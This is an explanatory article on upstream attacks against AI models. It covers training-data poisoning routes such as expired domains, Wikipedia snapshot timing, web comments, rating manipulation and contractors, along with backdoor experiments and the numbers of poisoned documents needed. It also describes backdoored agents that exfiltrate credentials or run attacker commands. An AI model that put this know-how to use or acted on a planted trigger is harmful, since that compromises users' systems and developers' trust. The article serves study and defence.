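# Upstream attacks on AI models: compromise before deployment, and what it means for platform guardrails

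## What is an upstream attack, and how does it differ from attacking a deployed model?

An upstream attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) model alters the model before it is deployed. The attacker tampers with the training data, the training process, or the files used to distribute the finished model. Better-known attacks target a model that is already deployed, such as when a user talks a chatbot out of its restrictions or someone hides instructions in a web page that the chatbot will read. These attacks don't alter the model itself, so it is still the one its developer meant to release.

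"Guardrails" is a loose term for the safeguards that companies running AI services put around a deployed model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request), usage limits, and checks on the actions a model proposes. A filter that looks for suspicious requests has little to detect when the request is ordinary and the fault is in the model.

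### From web page to coding assistant

A coding assistant is a language model that reads a programmer's files, writes code and runs commands in a terminal. Its development starts with text from the public web, which crawlers (programs that download pages in bulk) collect from a vast number of sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes who controls this stage. Site owners decide whether strangers can post on their pages. Whoever runs the crawler, either the model's developer or a data provider such as Common Crawl, decides what to collect and how to turn it into plain text. The developer then filters out duplicates, unwanted languages and pages that a classifier rates as poor. An outsider has little or no direct control over these decisions, but can post text on the web, such as in a comment section, and hope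 that it ends up in the training data.

The data that remains becomes the corpus for pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Nobody reads all of that text before training on it. Engineers inside the company can also change the data or the training code directly.

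A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they fine-tune it on examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Most of this data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think that poisoning it generally takes an insider. They also suspect that companies vet it less strictly than web data, where they expect problems. However, if a developer trains on its users' ratings, a group of users can shift the model's behavior without inside access by giving bad answers a thumbs-up.

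Many products also depend on models or datasets that other organisations produced. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security research paper, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to hijack a coding agent, up to running the attacker's code on the victim's machine.

At release, some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access. Others publish its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it without the developer's platform, change it and upload the changed copy. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent", although frontier AI agents can spot the anomalous edits. Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks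 to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026) notes that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in the wild. For closed models, Banerjee and Aarne worry about an adversary who trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate weights with the poisoned ones.

At deployment, the operator adds the system prompt, the tools, the guardrails and often retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read while it answers. Users and whoever wrote those documents then control what goes into the model, but this input ordinarily no longer changes the model itself.

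### What the attacker plants

Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Some poisoning is meant to have a general effect, such as making the model prefer one company's products. With a backdoor, the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a string or a circumstance. What the model does in response is called the payload. In the coding assistant, the trigger could be a certain string in a file path, and the payload a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The assistant would work normally for a programmer whose file paths don't contain the string.

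*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers from two American universities and the AI company Anthropic pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on a web corpus that they had mixed with poison documents. They then post-trained the models on only clean data to produce agents that write terminal commands. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), gives the results for the largest model. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text (the poison rate), the attack success rate was 92.7%, and the payload appeared in 0.0% of cases on ordinary requests.

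Attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model shows the payload, so it depends on what counts as a test. Here the researchers drew 32 answers to each triggered prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command, a convention known as Pass@32. If attempts are independent and all prompts equally susceptible, a model that produced the command on just 8% of its attempts would score about the same as the 92.7% reported here, because 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. The true rate per attempt could be well above or below 8%, since the pooled figure does not fix it. The measure also counts commands that the agent writes, which may never run. An attacker who can wait for thousands of sessions would hardly need a high success rate in each one, but the 92.7% figure is not an estimate of the danger in a single session.

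### One assistant, two attacks

Suppose two people want the assistant to do harm, and one of them attacks the running service. This attacker can sign on as a user and try a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the restrictions on the model's output. An attacker who isn't a user can still try indirect prompt injection, which means leaving instructions in a file or web page that the assistant will read while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so text meant as data can act as an instruction.

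The other attacker published documents that paired the trigger with the payload a year before the service launched, and never interacts with the service itself. Some of those documents were crawled, passed the filters and ended up in the pretraining data.

| | Jailbreak or prompt injection | Poison planted a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An account, or a document that the assistant will read | The ability to publish on the web |
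| Timing | Works during the session | Works after the next training run, if at all |
| Persistence | Usually ends with the session or with the removal of the document | Sits in the weights and in every copy of them |
| Users affected | The attacker's own session, or people whose assistant reads the document | Potentially all users whose work contains the trigger |
| Repair | Adjust a filter or prompt, delete the document | Train the behaviour away or retrain the model, then check the work it did |

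The contrast is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Vassilev and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts that work across many requests and some that carry over from one model to another, so many people can use a single discovery. Blocking one wording also leaves the underlying weakness in place. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect on the model.

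A backdoor also works only if its trigger appears in the deployed model's input. In their account of older, predictive AI systems, Vassilev and colleagues say backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model sees later. With a coding assistant, an attacker can rely on the victim to supply the trigger by choosing a string that already occurs in the victim's projects.

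The larger differences are in how many deployments an attack can affect and how hard the damage is to undo. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, uses the term "common-mode exposure" for the situation where many deployments depend on the same model, so one upstream compromise may affect them all. Graf and colleagues warn that undoing the effects of poisoned pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch.

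The output a compromised model has already produced may be an even larger problem. Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical case set in 2028, in which foreign intelligence officers poison a widely used coding agent so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software. The developer finds out nine months after release. By then nobody can tell which of the code written in those months is safe, and companies and agencies have to rewrite it. The same reasoning applies to any assistant whose output is kept after the session ends, because replacing the model doesn't fix that output.

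### Two threat models

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what the defender trusts. Defenders of AI systems differ on what to trust. Those who use a platform-centric threat model trust the model and look for threats to the deployed service from users and outside content. Those who use a model-centric threat model assume that the model itself, and everything that shaped it, could be compromised.

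Under a platform-centric approach, a company that adopts the coding assistant would screen prompts and watch for injected instructions. Under a model-centric approach, it would also investigate where the weights came from, who could have tampered with the training data, and how much damage the assistant could do if it were compromised. Some of this work still happens on the platform. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that attacker-controlled outputs do less harm.

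These labels are descriptive, and the field has not settled on them. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) uses "platform-centric" for a product that tracks what people do inside an app and selects what to show them next. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses "model-centric" for an armed force that connects its workflow directly to a supplier's model and lets that model enforce the boundaries, which is nearly the opposite of distrusting it.

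Established terminology classifies attacks by when they happen. Vassilev and colleagues describe a major division between attacks on training and attacks on inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests. They relate this division to what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training data can poison it, and one who controls the model can tamper with its weights. Jailbreaks require only the ability to send queries, while indirect prompt injection requires control over a resource that the model will read. A platform-centric threat model concentrates on inference, while a model-centric one also covers training.

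Not all upstream attacks happen during training. An attacker can edit published weights and upload them again after training but before deployment, and Vassilev and colleagues cover maliciously built models under supply-chain attacks. Upstream attackers can also cooperate with those who attack deployed models. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such collusion, discusses poisoning that makes a model behave more distinctively on its training examples. A second attacker can then query the finished model and more easily work out which records it was trained on.

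Another old scheme in information security is the triad of confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping systems uncorrupted) and availability (keeping them running). Upstream attacks fall mostly under integrity, though authors define integrity differently. *SoK*, an early survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), counts anything that induces outputs or behaviours of the adversary's choosing as an attack on integrity, which includes prompt injection. Banerjee and Aarne use integrity to mean that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure, so a prompt injection doesn't affect it. Their narrower definition is more useful for distinguishing an upstream attack from an attack on the service. Poisoning can also target confidentiality or availability. For example, an attacker who trains a model to answer with nonsense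 whenever a certain topic comes up has attacked availability.

### The same contrast in influence operations

People who study propaganda draw a similar distinction. A conventional influence operation depends on people seeing and believing its social media posts. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that poisoning removes this need for an audience. Users may never see the original material and instead encounter its effects later, in the answers of an AI system that has absorbed it. Graf and colleagues include this idea in their threat model, in which an attacker uses future language models to reach those models' users. The methods resemble those of a social media botnet, except that the material reaches web crawlers first.

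"LLM grooming" means publishing large amounts of slanted content so that large language models will learn or retrieve it. Hershkovitz's examples include the Russian-linked Pravda network. Defenders have to distinguish learning from retrieval, because slanted text in the training data changes the model, while slanted text retrieved during a conversation affects that answer and others like it. The operator can fix the retrieval problem by blocking the source. Such propaganda is also easier to notice than a backdoor because it needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think evaluators can uncover a systematic political bias by asking the model many questions on sensitive topics.

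### An old distinction

Researchers knew about both kinds of attack long before there were chatbots, so any shift towards a model-centric view is one of emphasis and practice. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to an email could fool a spam filter. They credit Barreno and colleagues with having sorted attacks by 2006 into those at training time and those at test time. They call an attack "causative" if the attacker can manipulate training data as well as test data, and "exploratory" if the attacker can manipulate only test data. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam classifiers. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues set out a threat model for the entire data pipeline and warned that anyone who can manipulate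 data collection can induce chosen behaviours in the model.

Attention shifted for a while to inputs that fool a trained model. In 2014 researchers found that changes too small to see could make image-recognition networks misread a picture. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on such inputs in the two years before their survey, and complained that many newcomers thought the field began in 2014.

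The way people build models has changed since then. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that language models go through several training stages, each with its own opportunities for poisoning, and that the datasets are too large and varied for anyone to inspect every sample. Vassilev and colleagues add that different organisations now often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it, so a flaw in one widely used model can spread to many products whose makers had no part in training it. Guidance for practitioners has begun to address these risks. In *Development-time threats*, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, tells organisations to extend data protection from the live system to the development environment.

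## How can an outsider get text into a model's training data?

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a large dataset at all. They found two reliable methods, both of which exploited the way maintainers distribute web datasets. Maintainers have since fixed some of the problem.

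### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original sites, whose content can change after the list is published. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later downloader see different content.

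"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each for less than $60 a year by buying lapsed domains. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But domains also lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile COYO-700M, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

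An attack like this only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether anyone was still downloading them, the team bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of an image. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) with the target and kept the original captions, which a domain buyer can't change. The model they trained put six of the ten pictures in the attacker's chosen category. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Ten targets per test is a small sample, but the results show that an attacker can do damage without writing the captions.

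The team looked for signs that anyone had already tried this but found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a squatter who was serving advertisements.

Maintainers can fix this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. The downloader can then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the team added a hash check to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still came without hashes.

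Hash checks also reject harmless changes, which gives maintainers one reason to hesitate to use them. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Sites often resize and recompress images, so a strict check would have discarded more than half of those still online. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models, still cites the expired-domain problem as a reason to prioritise securing web-scale datasets.

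### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

The second method works on text and uses Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Developers train on snapshots of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But if the edit is live when the snapshot process copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site.

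In 2022 the process that copied Wikipedia's articles started on fixed dates and went through them in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how long volunteers took to undo edits, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

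The team calculated these figures without making any edits. The calculations assume that the attacker edits every article once, though the team accepts that rate limits and bans would prevent editing on that scale. The 6.5% is more useful as the average chance that one well-timed edit survives into the snapshot. An attacker targeting a particular article can make the edit several times before this snapshot or try again at the next one.

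To defend against this, Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia either copy articles in random order over a longer period, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply the volunteers' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth of its previous level. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but nothing had changed at the time of the paper.

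Wikimedia has since changed the process, for other reasons. In January 2026 it stopped issuing mid-month snapshots and began publishing files from a new export system, which it recommended because they are more stable (Wikimedia, 2026). According to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the new system builds its files from a database table rather than through the old snapshot process. The published timing estimates may therefore not apply to it. But Wikimedia still uses the old process for its file of current articles, which is probably the file most people want for training a language model, so it isn't clear that an attacker would now find the timing any harder.

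### Posting comments across the web

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, which has no volunteers to undo bad edits and no trusted original to compare pages with. An attacker who owns websites can publish text on them and wait for the crawler to collect it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding pro-Kremlin propaganda sites in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues considered an attacker who owns no sites and uses software to post comments on other people's sites.

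They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training corpus:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the chance that the page has comments. The second is the chance that the posted text remains after the developer's software reduces the page to plain text, and the third is the chance that the resulting document passes the filters. The second and third factors each apply only to pages that got through the previous step.

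For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments with their own text in saved copies of pages, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three filters followed: simple rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses, then the language and quality checks.

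| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The text extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filter | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of the pages that reached them. The whole calculation is then 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

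Whether a planted comment survives the filters depends mostly on the page it sits on. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed all three filters, compared with 5.5% of the pages with planted ones, and Graf and colleagues didn't consider the difference significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival hardly improved. These results suggest that the current filters remove most planted comments only because they remove most pages, and that they provide little protection against a fluent comment on a respectable page.

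Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more text than all of Wikipedia contributes, but an attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach that share. A single release of Common Crawl covers billions of pages, so this would take tens of millions of posts.

### How many posts would it take?

A smaller attack may be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in models of several sizes with only 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts to get a page into the corpus succeed, so 250 poisoned pages would take 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, attempts. They consider this well within reach of automated posting.

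The figure is less reliable than it looks, partly because it counts attempts on random pages, 96.6% of which have no comments. An attacker would skip those. On pages with comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 successes would take only about 6,300 posts.

The formula also omits factors that make the attack harder. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% accepted comments from people without an account. A saved copy of a page also doesn't show whether the site has a spam filter or a moderator. The team posted comments automatically on WordPress, the most common platform, but did so on its own test installation, set to allow anonymous comments. Because the sample came from pages Common Crawl had already visited, the formula also doesn't account for the probability that the crawler returns after the attacker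 posts.

A bigger problem is that the two studies count different things. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. If the attack depends on the total amount of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match that. Getting them would take more than 200,000 posts on pages with comments, or over six million attempts on random pages. Short comments might do just as well if the attack depends instead on the number of separate documents. Neither team tested how many comment-length texts it takes to plant a backdoor.

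The two studies also used different kinds of text. Souly and colleagues trained their models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and most of each poisoned document was gibberish. Graf and colleagues measured how often short, fluent questions and answers survived. When they had a language model rewrite web pages, as some developers do to improve their data, gibberish almost always disappeared, while plain claims often survived. So the kind of text behind the 250-document result may not survive at the rate Graf and colleagues measured for comments.

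Depending on which assumption changes, the number of attempts could therefore be about thirty times lower or higher than 190,000, even before allowing for spam filters. The estimate still shows that an outsider could use this route, and that they would need at least thousands of posts, which site owners and developers could notice.

All of this describes one open set of filters, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* that nobody outside a company can observe from end to end whether its training data has been contaminated. They suggest measuring the first step by publishing harmless test pages and checking the server logs for which crawlers fetch them. This would show that a company had collected a page, but not whether it had kept the page or trained on it.

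### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to ads and found that almost nothing gets past the second step, even though anyone can pay an ad network to show an ad on thousands of pages without the site owners approving each one.

The ads are missing because Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, before any scripts run, and a script in the visitor's browser requests the ad afterwards. The team found more than a million ad slots on 330,567 saved pages. Of those slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none held a text ad.

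Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the team also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the ad slots then filled, but 75.9% of the ad units were frames from another site. The browser keeps their contents separate from the surrounding page, so a program that extracts the page's text misses them. Another 5.6% did have text in the page itself, but it consisted of Google's suggested topics and stray bits of code, none of it written by advertisers.

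The result covers only ads that networks place automatically. Sponsored articles are ordinary page text, so a crawler would collect them like any other article. Graf and colleagues left them out because the site owner has to agree to each one, which makes them hard to place in large numbers.

### Voting on a chatbot's answers

Outsiders can also influence post-training if a developer trains on its users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can only type prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. The model writes all the answers, so the attacker first has to get it to state a falsehood. The attacker's prompts told the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and the attacker gave a thumbs up whenever it chose the false one.

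The random choice matters because of how the training works. The main experiments used a method called KTO, which learns from individual votes. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, KTO uses the quantity

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer and π_ref is the probability that the original model gave to it. A thumbs up pushes *r* higher, which makes the answer more likely, and a thumbs down pushes it lower. If the model never states the falsehood, the attacker has nothing to vote for. If it always does so when prompted, the probability is already close to 1 and a vote can't raise it much. A prompt that produces the falsehood about half the time avoids both problems.

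The team trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, including 200 from the simulated attacker. In one test the falsehood was a description of an invented animal. The model picked the false description in 5% of two-option questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question they wanted to influence to the end of each prompt. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

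Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so at 51% the model no longer favored the truth but did not clearly favor the falsehood either. The effect was stronger for false financial news, where the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Even when 100 poisoned examples were diluted among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

Results were mixed on open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. When the attacker had voted for code that skips a security check on web connections, the model wrote that flaw into 60% of its solutions. But when the team asked about the invented animal or the false news, the model went back to its original answers in training runs of up to 5,000 examples, even with 40% of them poisoned. False answers appeared only with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and then in 16% of cases. Hillel and colleagues think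 it is easier to strengthen a model's existing behavior than to override its factual knowledge. If they are right, coding assistants are at more risk from this attack than chatbots that answer factual questions.

How well the attack works also depends on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes, the team reports poisoned choices in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open-ended answers. These results are a good deal weaker than those for KTO, though the team describes them as comparable.

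No one knows how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues used small open-weight models and put the attacker's votes directly into the training set. They acknowledge that companies may have safeguards the study couldn't test. A company that checked could easily spot hundreds of prompts asking for a random choice between the same two statements, and limiting how many votes count from each account would force the attacker to open more accounts.

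Users can have a similar effect unintentionally. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user jailbroke the model and then responded approvingly. A developer who treats approval as a sign of a good answer would be training the model to give in to jailbreaks.

### Contractors and public datasets

Companies often get post-training data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. They add that researchers have studied whether this is feasible much less than they have studied whether poisoning the web is. This possibility qualifies Banerjee and Aarne's view that poisoning post-training data generally takes an insider, because a contractor may have access to the data but to nothing else in the company.

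A contractor who writes example answers can write poisoned ones, and one who only compares answers can mark the worse one as better. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier attack, called RankPoison, in which a dishonest annotator's reversed labels taught a model to give unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. Reversing labels gives an attacker less control than writing answers. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a person who can only reverse labels in a fixed dataset can't add new comparisons, and each label's effect on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict.

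Smaller developers often download a public dataset instead of using contractors. Hillel and colleagues took their 1,800 honest ratings from one, and Graf and colleagues used another to turn their pretrained models into assistants. An attacker who publishes a useful dataset that includes some poisoned examples doesn't have to get past a crawler or a web filter, because developers choose to download it. Hashes don't prevent this, because they only show that a file hasn't changed since its maintainer published it. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume an honest maintainer.

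## How many poisoned documents does it take?

The figure of roughly 190,000 posts is based on the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran their study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that researchers had previously mostly assumed an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. An earlier pretraining experiment, for instance, gave the attacker 0.1% of the data.

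If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more data. A widely used rule is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion needs 260 billion. At the 2025 study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one.

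### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the amount of data that the rule prescribes. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

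Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish for the model to imitate. The team chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it in a pretrained model without first turning it into an assistant.

Their measure was perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)]

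If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as in a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

All four model sizes easily passed that threshold with 250 documents, and none did with 100. In Anthropic's published curves, the rise at the end of training with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four.

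The 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents were 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The runs on half and double the data help separate the effects of dataset size and model size. At a given model size, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents whether the model had trained on more or less clean text.

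The team tried three numbers of poisoned documents, and 250 was the middle one. The real minimum is probably lower. In Anthropic's curves, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to change after training on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250.

Gibberish is about the simplest payload possible, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also didn't post-train the 72 models, so these runs can't show whether the backdoor would have reached a finished product.

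### Documents, batches and gradient steps

The team also tested a different payload on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved during pretraining. They resumed training from the halfway point, adding documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

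Another experiment gave the same poison to copies of Pythia from early, midway and near the end of pretraining. The last copy had seen four times as much clean text as the first, but all three learned the backdoor after about the same amount of poison. When training then continued on clean data alone, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell.

The arrangement of the poisoned examples had some effect on how many the attack needed. A model trains on examples in batches and updates its weights once per batch, which is called a gradient step. The team varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often they inserted such a batch (every step, every second step or every fifth). The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more tightly.

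Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples produce one step if they share a batch, but fifty steps if they are spread over fifty batches, with each step starting from weights that the previous ones have already moved. Results from the three saved copies of Pythia fit this idea. When the team trained them on batches of only poisoned examples, it took four batches, or about 4,100 examples, for the attack to work, although the payload differed from the one in the 250-document experiment.

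If the hypothesis is right, it would explain why the percentage matters so little. A few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus will nearly all land in separate batches, and extra clean data doesn't reduce the number of steps that contain poison. The team leaves testing this directly to further work.

### The same test in fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse the rest. They varied the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate hardly changed for a given number of poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

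success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

An 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000, according to the fitted formula. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the data equally well.

This experiment tested only one kind of dilution. For each poisoned example, the dataset also contained one harmful request without the trigger, which the model refused. Only the amount of unrelated, harmless data increased. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data doesn't weaken the backdoor, but not whether adding many more refusals would.

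The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service and got similar results. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number did depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the weights. On the smallest dataset, it ranged from 20 examples at the highest rate tested to 90 at the lowest. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't be sure how many examples will be enough.

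### Harder behaviours and stronger documents

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) repeated the comparison between the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data, using a more dangerous payload. The backdoored agent does what the user asks, but once the system date reaches a chosen year, it also sends the user's credentials to the attacker. The study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

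The share of poison didn't predict success here either, but the attack needed many more poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even where poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with the hundredfold range that Souly and colleagues used, so this is a narrower test of dilution.

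At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a backdoor that needed only about 25 examples. Lelle trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model, to classify prompts as malicious or harmless. The payload was a single word, the label for "harmless".

| Study | Behaviour planted | Training | Poisoned examples needed |
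|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | More than 100; 250 was enough |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Theft of credentials by an agent | Fine-tuning, 4 billion parameters | 750 to 1,000 for 90% success |
| Lelle | Wrong one-word label | Adapter, 1.5 billion parameters | About 25 for 100% success |

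These studies differ in their models, training methods and definitions of success, so the table can't isolate the effect of the payload. It does show that the number of documents needed isn't always 250. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a single run in which a model was pretrained on data containing 2,500 poisoned documents and then given clean post-training. The resulting agent produced the attacker's command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts.

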